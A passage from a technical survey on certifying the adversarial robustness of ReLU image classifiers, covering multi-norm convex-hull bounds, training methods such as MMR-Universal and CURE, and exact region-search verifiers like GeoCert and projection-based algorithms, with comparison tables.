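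The hull's advantage in the 2-norm is greatest when $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is close to $\sqrt d$. The ratio of the two bounds is then about 3.8 for MNIST (784 inputs) and 5.3 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs), and it grows roughly as $d^{1/4}/\sqrt2$.

A ReLU network is affine only within each region, so the hull bound applies only if both balls avoid the activation hyperplanes as well as being certified by a verifier. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) makes the same distinction with an adversary that interpolates between perturbations of different types. A linear classifier that is robust to each type is also robust to the mixtures, but this can fail for non-linear classifiers. On some data distributions, a model can resist both 1-norm and $\infty$-norm perturbations, but no model can resist their mixtures.

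Trained networks may behave better than this worst case. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 were as robust to mixtures as to the separate perturbations, as one would expect of a locally linear model. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, conjecture that the hull argument holds approximately for whole networks and use it to simplify adversarial training. For the radii usual in attacks on CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_1=12$ and $\epsilon_\infty=8/255$, the union guarantees a 2-norm radius of at most 0.219, while the hull gives about 0.61. The usual 2-norm target is 0.5, so training against the two extreme norms might be enough to reach it.

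To test this, they took a network trained against $\infty$-norm attacks and trained it for three more passes through the data, using only 1-norm and $\infty$-norm attacks. It then withstood 2-norm attacks on 68.1% of test images. Training on the worst of three attacks, one of them in the 2-norm, gave 67.0% and took almost three times as long. This supports the conjecture, but only for robustness to attacks.

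### The binding term can change with the norm

The 1-norm distance to a hyperplane is short when a single pixel has a large weight, and the $\infty$-norm distance is short when many pixels have some weight. The nearest hyperplane can therefore depend on the norm. The following invented example has three hyperplanes around an input with 784 pixels.

| Hyperplane | Pixels with equal weight | 1-norm distance | 2-norm distance | $\infty$-norm distance |
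|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, first rival class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision, second rival class | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Activation | 10 | 1.1 | 0.348 | 0.11 |

In the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm, the nearest hyperplane is a decision hyperplane, so the certified radii of 1 and 0.1 are exact. In the 2-norm, the activation hyperplane is nearest, and its distance of 0.348 is only a lower bound on the robust radius. The type of hyperplane that is nearest in both extreme norms is therefore not always nearest in the norms between them. The hull bound for the 2-norm is 0.316, close to the direct value of 0.348.

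Adding a second activation hyperplane that depends on one pixel and lies 0.2 away in every norm lowers $\rho_1$ from 1 to 0.2 and leaves $\rho_\infty$ at 0.1. The hull bound in the 2-norm falls from 0.316 to 0.141, while the direct calculation gives 0.2. An activation boundary that is close in only one of the two norms can thus reduce the certified radius for every $p$ in between, even if the radius in the other norm is exact.

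### Training against both extreme norms

To increase $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ together, Croce and Hein extended the maximum margin regularizer to two norms. They rank the hyperplanes by distance separately in each norm. Their penalty, MMR-Universal, is

$$\sum_{p\in\{1,\infty\}}\lambda_p\left[\frac1{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big\{0,1-\frac{d_{B,p}^{\,i}}{\gamma_p}\Big\}+\frac1{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\max\Big\{0,1-\frac{\bar d_{D,p}^{\,i}}{\gamma_p}\Big\}\right].$$

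The 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm each have their own weight $\lambda_p$ and threshold $\gamma_p$, and the 2-norm has no term. In the reported networks, the weight on the $\infty$-norm was 4 to 13 times the weight on the 1-norm, and $k_B$ fell from 20% to 5% of the hidden units during training. These shares are at least twice those used for a single norm.

Croce and Hein tested robustness to the union of three balls, in the 1-norm, 2-norm and $\infty$-norm. They took $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ from earlier work and chose $\epsilon_1$ so that the hull would guarantee a 2-norm radius slightly larger than $\epsilon_2$. No ball contained another. On ordinarily trained networks, none of the adversarial examples from a 1-norm attack lay inside the $\infty$-norm ball, and none from an $\infty$-norm attack lay inside the 1-norm ball, so the union gives an attacker options that neither ball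 alone does.

The table gives results for the same small convolutional architecture as in the 2019 comparison. An image counts as certified only if a verifier proves that its class holds throughout all three balls. The last column gives the lowest upper bound that any of ten other training methods achieved. All errors are in percent.

| Dataset | $\epsilon_1;\ \epsilon_2;\ \epsilon_\infty$ | Test error | Robust error, union | Best rival upper bound |
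|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 3.04 | 12.4–20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 18.57 | 43.5–52.9 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 3; 0.2; 4/255 | 15.98 | 51.6–52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2; 0.1; 2/255 | 46.96 | 63.8–64.6 | 98.0 |

Of the 40 upper bounds for the rival methods, only three are below 98%. Networks trained for certified robustness in one norm usually had no certificate in another. For example, training on the convex outer bound in the $\infty$-norm gave a certified error of 4.4% on MNIST in that norm, but 100% in the 1-norm and the 2-norm. Attacks in the 1-norm and the 2-norm succeeded on less than 4% of the images, so the network may have been robust in those norms without being certifiable.

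The 2-norm results are the best evidence for the hull idea. On all four datasets, MMR-Universal had its lowest certified error in the 2-norm, the one norm it was not trained for. On three of them, its 2-norm error was also lower than that of MMR trained on the 2-norm: 10.4% against 14.3% on MNIST, 34.6% against 36.6% on traffic signs, and 53.6% against 56.3% on CIFAR-10. These figures come from a convex bound that allows units to switch, so they do not measure how often the hull theorem itself certifies an image.

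Penalizing one norm and training against attacks in the other was not a substitute for penalizing both. A network trained with MMR in the 1-norm and adversarial training in the $\infty$-norm was certifiably robust on most MNIST images in the 1-norm and 2-norm but on none in the $\infty$-norm, although Croce and Hein did not run the exact solver on this network.

A network with better certificates can still be easier to attack. On traffic signs, MMR-Universal's upper bound of 52.4% is below the attack error of every rival except adversarial training on all three norms, so it is more robust than those nine rivals on the images tested. But on the other datasets, attacks succeeded more often on MMR-Universal than on several rivals. On MNIST, its attack error was 12.4%, compared with 4.9% for adversarial training on all three norms, whose upper bound was 100%. MMR-Universal also had the highest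 test error of all methods on MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, its error was 6 percentage points above that of the next-worst method and twice that of plain training, though Croce and Hein call the overall increase in test error slight.

A larger network did not clearly help. On MNIST it lowered the certified error in the 1-norm from 20.8% to 11.2%, but the union bound was 48.8% because Croce and Hein certified the $\infty$-norm without the exact solver. They acknowledge in their 2021 paper that MMR-Universal works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

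### Later certificates for several norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, obtained much lower certified errors without using activation regions. Their method, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, an interval containing every value each unit can take. To keep these intervals narrow, CURE propagates only a small box around an adversarial example. It computes a loss from the resulting bounds for the 2-norm and for the $\infty$-norm, trains on the larger of the two, and adds a term that brings the output bounds for the two norms closer together. It also keeps the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the certified update.

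After training, they certified robustness in each of the three balls with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with a search over cases. The table shows their certified accuracies converted to errors, in percent. The baseline uses a method called SABR to train for the $\infty$-norm alone.

| Dataset | $\epsilon_1;\ \epsilon_2;\ \epsilon_\infty$ | Test error, CURE | Certified union error, baseline | Certified union error, CURE |
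|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1; 0.5; 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| MNIST | 2; 1; 0.3 | 2.0 | 61.5 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5; 0.25; 2/255 | 24.0 | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1; 0.5; 8/255 | 50.5 | 96.5 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5; 0.25; 2/255 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 69.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 72/255; 36/255; 1/255 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 77.6 |

Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first deterministic framework for certified robustness to several norms, but MMR-Universal came earlier. The first row has the same 1-norm and $\infty$-norm radii as the MNIST test of MMR-Universal and a larger 2-norm radius, yet CURE's certified error is 2.5%, compared with 20.8% for MMR-Universal. Even the baseline, trained for one norm, reached 5.1%. Most of the improvement since 2020 on this test must therefore come from better single-norm training, a larger network or a stronger verifier, rather than from training for several norms.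 The comparison doesn't show how much each of these three contributed.

At larger radii, training for several norms matters more. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon_\infty=8/255$, the baseline certified 36.3% of images in the $\infty$-norm but only 3.5% in the union, compared with 26.3% for CURE. The abstract reports gains in certified accuracy over the baseline of 32.0, 25.8 and 10.6 percentage points on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet results come from 170 images.

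These comparisons also depend on tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) searched systematically over the settings of methods based on interval bounds and found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier work had suggested, especially at larger radii. Small differences, such as the one on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, may disappear under such a search. The rise from 3.5% to 26.3% is probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

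CURE's certificates cover only three norms. The verifier lets units switch inside each ball, so the network need not be affine there, and the hull argument does not apply. For another norm, such as $p=1.5$, the certificates guarantee only the largest ball in that norm that fits inside the union of the three certified balls.

Randomized smoothing can also cover two norms. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The size of the majority determines a certified radius, which is valid only with high probability. Gaussian noise is best for the 2-norm and uniform noise for the 1-norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) makes a smoothed prediction with each type of noise. If the two predictions agree, the classifier takes the larger radius in each norm; otherwise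 it abstains. In one CIFAR-10 test, adding the uniform-noise prediction to the Gaussian one raised the average 1-norm radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the average 2-norm radius at 0.742.

The hull argument may be useful here too, because it needs only a convex set on which the class is known to be constant. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves that the region certified from a smoothed classifier's value and gradient at the input is convex, so if that region contains a 1-norm ball and an $\infty$-norm ball, it also contains their convex hull. The argument does not extend to two regions certified with different noise, as in the method of Nandi and colleagues, because the union of such regions need not be convex.

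Defences tested only by attacks have scaled to larger images. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports that 39.65% of ImageNet-100 images were still classified correctly under attacks in all three norms, and that ordinary accuracy was 73.58%. Because the 39.65% was measured with attacks, it is not comparable with CURE's certified accuracies.

None of the guarantees above covers an attacker who may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, a threat that corresponds to "$p=0$". The images that differ from $x$ in at most $t$ pixels do not form a convex set, but an affine function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, prove that this hull is the box of valid images intersected with a scaled 1-norm ball. To minimize an affine function over the hull, one finds how much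 changing each pixel can lower the function and adds up the $t$ largest decreases. They use this to tighten linear bounds through a network, which made an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. The same sum could be compared with the numerators of $d_B$ and $d_D$. If no choice of $t$ pixels can bring any activation or decision inequality to zero, no change to $t$ pixels alters the class.

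## Searching beyond the nearest activation boundary

When $d_B$ is the smaller distance, the certified ball ends at an activation boundary, although the class is often the same on the other side. The network is also affine there, with a formula that is as easy to compute as the first. An algorithm can cross the boundary, measure the distances from the original input to the boundaries of the new region, and continue outwards. Each crossing can raise the certified radius. The radius is exact once the search has covered everything nearer than the closest decision boundary. How far the search gets depends mainly on how many regions lie inside the ball.

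### Crossing one boundary

If the nearest activation boundary belongs to unit $i$ of layer $l$, crossing it flips that unit's state. Jordan and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights and biases, every other unit keeps its state. Flipping one entry of the activation pattern therefore gives the pattern of the neighbouring region, and the recursion for $V^{(l)}$ and $a^{(l)}$ gives that region's affine map and half-spaces. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls this way of exploring a network "polytope marching".

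Much of the earlier calculation remains valid. The matrices of layers $1$ to $l$ do not depend on the state of unit $i$, so they stay the same. If the unit switches off, the inputs to the next layer become

$$V^{(l+1)}z+a^{(l+1)}-W^{(l+1)}_{\cdot i}\big(\langle V^{(l)}_i,z\rangle+a^{(l)}_i\big),$$

where $W^{(l+1)}_{\cdot i}$ is column $i$ of the weight matrix. If the unit switches on, the minus sign becomes a plus. The expression in brackets is the input to unit $i$, which is zero on the boundary, so the old and new formulas agree there.

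The rule of one flip fails when two units switch along the same hyperplane. In Wurm's network $\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)$, both units change state at $t=0$, and flipping only one of them gives a pattern that occurs only at that point. Such exact coincidences have probability zero for random weights, but they are easy to produce when building a network by hand.

### Visiting regions in order of distance

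Consider a search that has visited some regions, starting with the region of $x$. Let $\rho$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest face that separates a visited region from an unvisited one. A straight path from $x$ to any unvisited point has to leave the visited regions through such a face, so every input closer than $\rho$ lies in a visited region. Let $u$ be the distance to the nearest piece of the decision boundary inside the visited regions. Then

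$$r(x)\ \ge\ \min\{\rho,u\},\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x)=u\ \text{ if }\ u\le\rho.$$

This has the same form as the theorem for one region, with $\rho$ in place of $d_B$ and $u$ in place of $d_D$. But $u$ uses only the parts of the decision hyperplanes that lie in their own regions, while $d_D$ uses the whole hyperplane. It is natural to cross the nearest separating face first, because $\rho$ cannot rise until the search has crossed that face.

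The search can treat each rival class separately and then keep the nearest tie with the current class $c$. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* that this tie is always on the decision boundary for any continuous classifier with a unique prediction at $x$, so the search doesn't need to check for higher-scoring third classes. If a third class scores higher at a tie between $c$ and a rival $s$, that tie is not on the decision boundary, but the third class must have tied with $c$ at a point closer to $x$.

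The two-unit network $g(x)=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(x_2)-1$ illustrates the effect of searching across one activation boundary. The two distances certified a radius of 0.5 at $(2,0.5)$, but the robust radius there is 1.118. The table lists the boundaries of the region where both units are on and of the region below the axis $x_2=0$, where the second unit is off. Distances are in the 2-norm.

| Region | Boundary | Distance to the whole line | Distance to the part in the region |
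|---|---|---|---|
| Both units on | activation, $x_2=0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both units on | activation, $x_1=0$ | 2 | 2 |
| Both units on | decision, $x_1+x_2=1$ | 1.061 | 1.118 |
| Second unit off | activation, $x_1=0$ | 2 | 2.062 |
| Second unit off | decision, $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1.118 |

After the search has crossed $x_2=0$, the nearest remaining activation boundary is 2 away, so the certified radius now depends on the decision lines. If we measure distances to whole lines, the radius is 1.0, because the line $x_1=1$ passes that close to the input. But the nearest point on this line, $(1,0.5)$, lies above the axis, where the formula $g=x_1-1$ does not apply. If we measure only to the parts inside the regions, both decision pieces are 1.118 away, at the point $(1,0)$ where they meet, and the certificate is exact.

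The three algorithms below differ mainly in which of the two columns they use. An algorithm can compute the distance to a whole line or hyperplane with the closed formula, but it has to solve an optimization problem to find the distance to part of a hyperplane.

### Checking up to five neighbours

Croce and colleagues used a short version of this search to improve their lower bounds. They sort the activation hyperplanes of the first region by distance, taking the box of valid images into account. The distance to the nearest hyperplane is a lower bound $l$, and the distance to the part of the decision boundary inside the region is an upper bound $u$. If $l<u$, they flip the unit of the nearest hyperplane and compute the new region. They lower $u$ if the new region contains a closer piece of the decision boundary, and add the new region's hyperplanes to the list. The next distance on the list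 becomes $l$. If $l$ exceeds $u$, $u$ is the exact radius. Otherwise they repeat the process with the next hyperplane, stopping after five neighbouring regions.

At $(2,0.5)$, the search needs to check only one neighbouring region. The bounds start at $l=0.5$ and $u=1.118$. When the search crosses into the neighbouring region, $l$ rises to 2, which exceeds $u$, so the radius is 1.118. The procedure measures distance to the whole hyperplane for each activation boundary, but only to the part of each decision boundary that lies within its region. Using whole activation hyperplanes is safe because it can only make $l$ smaller.

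On the networks trained with MMR, the average certified 2-norm radius rose as follows. The last column repeats Wong and Kolter's convex bound for comparison.

| Network | First region | Up to five neighbours | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

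On Fashion-MNIST, checking the neighbours closed more than half of the gap to the convex bound, but on MNIST it closed only about a seventh. The traffic-sign averages did not change because the radius was already exact for nearly all of those images. Five crossings help little when many activation hyperplanes lie at similar distances, since the sixth is hardly farther away than the first. Croce and colleagues only sketch the procedure and do not report results for a higher limit on crossings.

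### GeoCert and the faces of the regions

Jordan and colleagues removed the limit on the number of regions. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a priority queue, a list that always returns its nearest entry first. It works in these steps:

1. Compute the distance from $x$ to every face of the first region, including the pieces of the decision boundary inside it, and put the faces in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest face from the queue.
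3. If this face belongs to the decision boundary, return its distance, which is the exact robust radius.
4. Otherwise, open the region on the other side, unless the search has already visited it, add its faces to the queue, and go back to step 2.

At $(2,0.5)$, GeoCert removes the face $x_2=0$ at distance 0.5, opens the region below it, and then removes a decision face at distance 1.118. The distances of the removed faces never decrease, so the latest one is a certified radius even if the user stops the search early.

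The queue stays manageable because the regions form a polyhedral complex, meaning that whenever two regions meet, their intersection is a face of both. Two bricks of different heights standing side by side do not form a polyhedral complex, because the whole side of the lower brick touches only part of the side of the higher one. In a complex, a face separates at most two regions, and the boundary of any union of regions consists of whole faces. The union therefore has at most as many boundary pieces as its regions have half-spaces in total. Jordan and colleagues show that this bound can fail for polytopes that do not form a complex by constructing $k$ polytopes in $n$ dimensions, with only two half-spaces each, whose union has a boundary of at least the order of $k^{n-1}$ convex pieces.

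They prove that a ReLU network produces a complex by adding one unit at a time. The units of the first layer cut the input space with hyperplanes, which gives a complex. A unit in a later layer cuts each existing region with a hyperplane specific to that region. Because the unit's input is a continuous function, the cuts in two neighbouring regions meet their common face in the same place, and the new pieces again fit together face to face. The decision boundary cuts the regions in the same way, because it is the set where a continuous difference of scores is zero.

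Computing the distance to a face is harder than computing the distance to a hyperplane because the nearest point must satisfy all the inequalities of the region, one of them with equality. This is a linear program in the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm, and a quadratic program in the 2-norm. A region can have as many faces as the network has hidden units, so one region may require dozens or hundreds of programs. GeoCert avoids some of them by first running an attack. If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance $U$, GeoCert can ignore faces farther away than $U$. It therefore needs no program for units that provably keep their state within distance $U$ of the input.

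A second version of GeoCert orders the faces by the distance of a point plus a lower bound on how much farther the decision boundary must be, computed from a bound on the network's slope. This steers the search away from directions in which the class is safe and gives a useful certificate before the first crossing.

### What GeoCert achieved

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7, using two small networks trained to tell them apart. One network had hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units, and the other had two hidden layers of 20 units each. They compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip, a quick certificate based on slope bounds, and with mixed-integer programming, in which a general solver represents each unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable. The table gives average radii and times.

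| Network and norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | Time, GeoCert | Time, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units, $\infty$-norm | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 units, $\infty$-norm | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 units, 2-norm | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 units, 2-norm | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The two exact methods, GeoCert and mixed-integer programming, found the same radii, which were 21% to 42% larger than those from Fast-Lip. Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second. Mixed-integer programming was faster than GeoCert in all four cases, and almost six times faster in one.

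GeoCert did better when neither exact method had time to finish. On a network with three layers of 20 units and a limit of five minutes per image, it gave a larger lower bound than mixed-integer programming on every image tested. For five randomly chosen images, its bounds were between 1.356 and 2.499, compared with 1.0 or 2.0 from the solver. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the solver, which tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not return values in between. GeoCert's bounds on these five images were 3% to 28% larger than Fast-Lip's.

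The exact radii again showed that attacks can overestimate robustness. GeoCert found adversarial examples that were on average 31.6% closer to the original images than those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the work per region with LayerCert, an algorithm that fixes the states of the units one layer at a time. The first layer divides the input space into large regions, the second layer divides each of these into smaller ones, and so on. LayerCert searches these nested regions in order of distance and computes distances only to neighbours that differ in the layer under consideration. GeoCert treats every small region separately and repeats the first-layer calculations for each. When both algorithms use the same distance as priority, LayerCert provably needs fewer and smaller convex programs.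 It can also discard a large region and everything inside it if a quick bound shows that the region contains no decision boundary. Lim and colleagues report that all their variants beat GeoCert with distance priority, and that in most experiments the variants with such bounds also beat the slope-guided version of GeoCert.

### Projections onto hyperplanes

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, gave up the convex programs altogether. Their algorithm takes a radius $\epsilon$ and answers "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". In every region it measures the distance to whole hyperplanes with the closed formula:

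1. If a decision hyperplane of the region is closer than $\epsilon$, compute its nearest point to $x$ and run the network on it. If the class there differs from that of $x$, or is tied with it, the point is an adversarial example and the answer is "not robust". If the class is the same, the answer is "unknown".
2. Otherwise, for every activation hyperplane closer than $\epsilon$, flip its unit and put the resulting pattern in a queue, unless the search has already visited it.
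3. Repeat with the next pattern in the queue. If the queue is empty, the answer is "robust".

If the algorithm answers "robust", there is no adversarial example within $\epsilon$. If there were one, the straight path to it would cross only activation boundaries closer than $\epsilon$, so the algorithm would visit every region on the path. In the last region, it would find a decision hyperplane closer than $\epsilon$ and could not answer "robust".

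At $(2,0.5)$ with $\epsilon=0.9$, the decision line of the first region is 1.061 away, outside the ball. The axis $x_2=0$ crosses the ball, so the algorithm visits the region below it. The decision line there is 1.0 away, and no other unvisited region intersects the ball, so the algorithm returns "robust".

With $\epsilon=1.2$, the first decision line crosses the ball. Its nearest point is $(1.25,-0.25)$, where $g=0.25$ and the class is unchanged, so the answer is "unknown". The network is not robust at this radius, because at $(0.95,-0.05)$, which is 1.185 away, $g=-0.05$ and the class is B. With $\epsilon=1.1$ the answer is "unknown" for the same reason, but the network is robust, since its radius is 1.118. Checking the nearest point of the whole line cannot distinguish these two cases. Convex programs would settle both, because they measure the distance to the part of a line inside its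 region. For $\epsilon=1.2$ one program is enough, because it finds a tie at distance 1.118. For $\epsilon=1.1$ the search needs a second program in the region below the axis, where the whole decision line is only 1.0 away but the part inside the region is again 1.118 away. Fromherz and colleagues mention such a fallback but did not use it.

Because the algorithm does not solve convex programs, it may also search regions that contain no inputs. Some activation hyperplanes do not border the region, and flipping their units can produce activation patterns that no input has. Searching these empty regions takes time, and the algorithm may meet a decision hyperplane there that is unrelated to the network's behaviour. Such a hyperplane can cause an "unknown" but never a false "robust".

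A variant with a priority queue returns a certified radius instead of an answer for a fixed $\epsilon$. It visits hyperplanes in order of distance and stops at the first decision hyperplane. At $(2,0.5)$ it returns 1.0. At $(0.2,-0.1)$, where the two distances certified only 0.1, it visits all four quadrants and stops at the line $x_1+x_2=1$. The classes tie at the nearest point of that line, $(0.65,0.35)$, so the result of 0.636 is exact.

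If the basic algorithm meets an inconclusive decision hyperplane, it can also continue through the rest of the queue to look for an adversarial example. On four MNIST networks, with 100 images each, this reduced the total number of "unknown" answers from 40 to 15. The median time rose by half on one network and by a quarter on another, and hardly changed on the other two.

### The comparison on 100 inputs

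Fromherz and colleagues compared their projection-based algorithm with GeoCert and mixed-integer programming on 100 test images per network, using a 2-norm radius of 0.25 and a time limit of 120 seconds per image. They trained the MNIST networks on adversarial examples and the Fashion-MNIST networks with MMR. Each cell gives the median time, the number of "unknown" answers (for projections only) and the number of timeouts.

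| Network | Hidden units | Projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 0.012 s; 4; 1 | 10.99 s; 9 | 97.02 s; 33 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 120 | 0.174 s; 5; 7 | 78.93 s; 42 | over 120 s; 100 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 180 | 7.389 s; 3; 37 | over 120 s; 80 | over 120 s; 100 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 120 | 6.712 s; 3; 37 | over 120 s; 73 | over 120 s; 100 |
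| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | 800 | 0.025 s; 4; 1 | 54.85 s; 41 | over 120 s; 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 1,200 | 0.087 s; 3; 19 | over 120 s; 67 | over 120 s; 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 2,000 | 0.057 s; 7; 0 | over 120 s; 50 | over 120 s; 100 |

On the smallest network, projections were about 900 times as fast as GeoCert and 8,000 times as fast as mixed-integer programming. They also decided 95 of the 100 images within the time limit, compared with 91 for GeoCert and 67 for mixed-integer programming. In total, 82 images were classified correctly and proved robust, and attacks showed that at most 84 could be both correct and robust, so giving up exactness missed at most two such images on this network.

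Projections are faster partly because they consist of gradients and inner products, which a graphics processor can compute for many regions at once, while the other two methods depend on general optimization solvers. The 2-norm is also the hardest case for those solvers. With an $\infty$-norm radius of 0.01, mixed-integer programming combined with a quick preliminary bound decided every image on all six networks tested and was faster than projections on one of them.

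Projections were also worse at finding adversarial examples in the $\infty$-norm. Over the six networks they found 14, while the other methods showed that 35 images had one. A hyperplane can have many nearest points in this norm, and the algorithm tries only one.

GeoCert was faster than mixed-integer programming in this comparison but slower in Jordan and colleagues' comparison. Jordan and colleagues computed full robustness radii, which averaged about 1.6 in the 2-norm, for networks that separate two digits. This comparison tested robustness at a distance of 0.25, so GeoCert could stop after searching the regions within that distance, which may explain much of the reversal.

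The Fashion-MNIST results suggest that the region penalty reduces timeouts. An adversarially trained network with 120 units in three layers had 37 timeouts, but an MMR network with 2,000 units had none. Fromherz and colleagues set both MMR thresholds to 2.5, ten times the test radius, so that few activation boundaries would remain inside the ball. The comparison isn't controlled because the datasets differ, but it is hard to explain why the network with more units had fewer timeouts unless its regions were larger.

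The large regions of these networks came with lower accuracy. On the 20-layer network, the algorithm proved robustness for 86 images, but the network classified only 61 of them correctly. The gap was larger for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with the ReLU stability loss of Xiao and colleagues. At a radius of 0.1, the algorithm decided all 100 images with a median time of 0.058 seconds and proved 86 robust. The network classified only 27 of these correctly, so the other 59 certificates guarantee that a wrong answer will not change within that radius.

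For still larger networks, Fromherz and colleagues ran the priority-queue variant for 60 seconds per image and compared its certified radius with that of FastLin, a linear bound that takes less than two seconds. The variant's average radius was 0.124 versus FastLin's 0.078 on one Fashion-MNIST network, 0.134 versus 0.092 on a second, and 0.083 versus 0.021 on a third. They summarize the improvement as 3 to 25 times, but the median ratios for the three networks correspond to improvements of about 3, 1.4 and 29 times. Only four of the radii were provably exact.

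### The number of regions in the ball

An exact search that uses distance alone has to visit every region that comes closer to the input than the decision boundary does. Lim and colleagues bound the running time of such methods by a constant times the number of activation regions times the time to solve one convex program. Projections greatly reduce the last factor but not the number of regions.

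The number of regions within the search radius can grow very quickly as the radius increases. Suppose that 100 mutually perpendicular activation hyperplanes lie at the same 2-norm distance $t$ from the input. A region on the far side of $k$ of them is $\sqrt{k}\,t$ away, and there are $\binom{100}{k}$ such regions. Counting the input's own region, there are 101 regions within distance $t$, 5,051 within $\sqrt2\,t$, and about 4.1 million within $2t$. Checking five neighbours would not raise the certified radius, because 95 hyperplanes would remain at distance $t$. If training doubles $t$, the ball that reached 4.1 million regions reaches only 101 at the same radius.

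The hyperplanes in real networks are not perpendicular or equally distant, and GeoCert opened far fewer regions in small networks. Jordan and colleagues report the average number it opened over 50 images before reaching the exact radius.

| Digits | Network | Ordered by distance | Guided by a slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 70 units | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 and 7 | 40 units | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| All ten | 70 units | 17.1 | 9.7 |
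| All ten | 40 units | 90.3 | 27.5 |

A network with 70 units could have up to $2^{70}\approx10^{21}$ activation patterns. Jordan and colleagues tested the 70-unit network that separates two digits by enlarging an $\infty$-norm ball around each of several images until it covered all valid images. They never counted more than 73 regions. They had trained the network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which may have left many units with little effect.

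The 70-unit network had fewer regions than the 40-unit one. One likely reason is that its first layer has only 10 units, so everything after it depends on ten linear combinations of the pixels. The number of dimensions limits the number of regions, since $m$ hyperplanes divide an $n$-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{m}{j}$ regions. For $m=40$, this maximum is about $10^{12}$ when $n$ is at least 40, but only about $10^9$ when $n=10$. The projection algorithm's timeouts fit this explanation. Of the two MNIST networks with 120 units, the one with layers of 40 had 37 timeouts and the one with layers of 20 had seven.

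None of these exact searches worked on large networks unless the networks had been trained to have few activation boundaries near the data. In 2019, GeoCert was limited to networks with a few dozen units. A year later, projections began to time out often when networks reached 120 to 180 units.

### Exact geometric methods since 2025

Recent work has not removed this limit. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) still describes enumerating all regions as intractable, and notes that existing methods solve linear programs within a confined part of the input space. Stargalla and colleagues list several algorithms that start from one region and successively enumerate all its neighbours. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* argues that many of the $2^n$ possible patterns are very rare or occur only far outside a system's operating range,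 so marching from realistic inputs can avoid them. This argument is insufficient for certification, because an adversarial example may lie in one of the rare regions.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proposes dividing the input space only where necessary. For a cell that still contains several activation regions, the method keeps an upper and a lower bound on the difference between two class scores. Where the lower bound is positive, the first class certainly scores higher, and where the upper bound is negative, the second does. The method narrows the uncertain zone around the decision boundary by first dividing the cells with the widest gap between the bounds, regardless of their distance from a given input. The bounds stay valid throughout, so a user can stop at any point.

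In a cell with a single affine formula, the same paper gives the distance to the decision boundary inside the cell as the distance to the whole decision hyperplane. The two distances are equal only if the nearest point of the hyperplane lies in the cell. Otherwise the distance to the hyperplane is a lower bound, such as the 1.061 at $(2,0.5)$.

Exact radii are also used to test verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes them by mixed-integer programming, then chooses test radii just small enough that the correct answer is known to be "robust".

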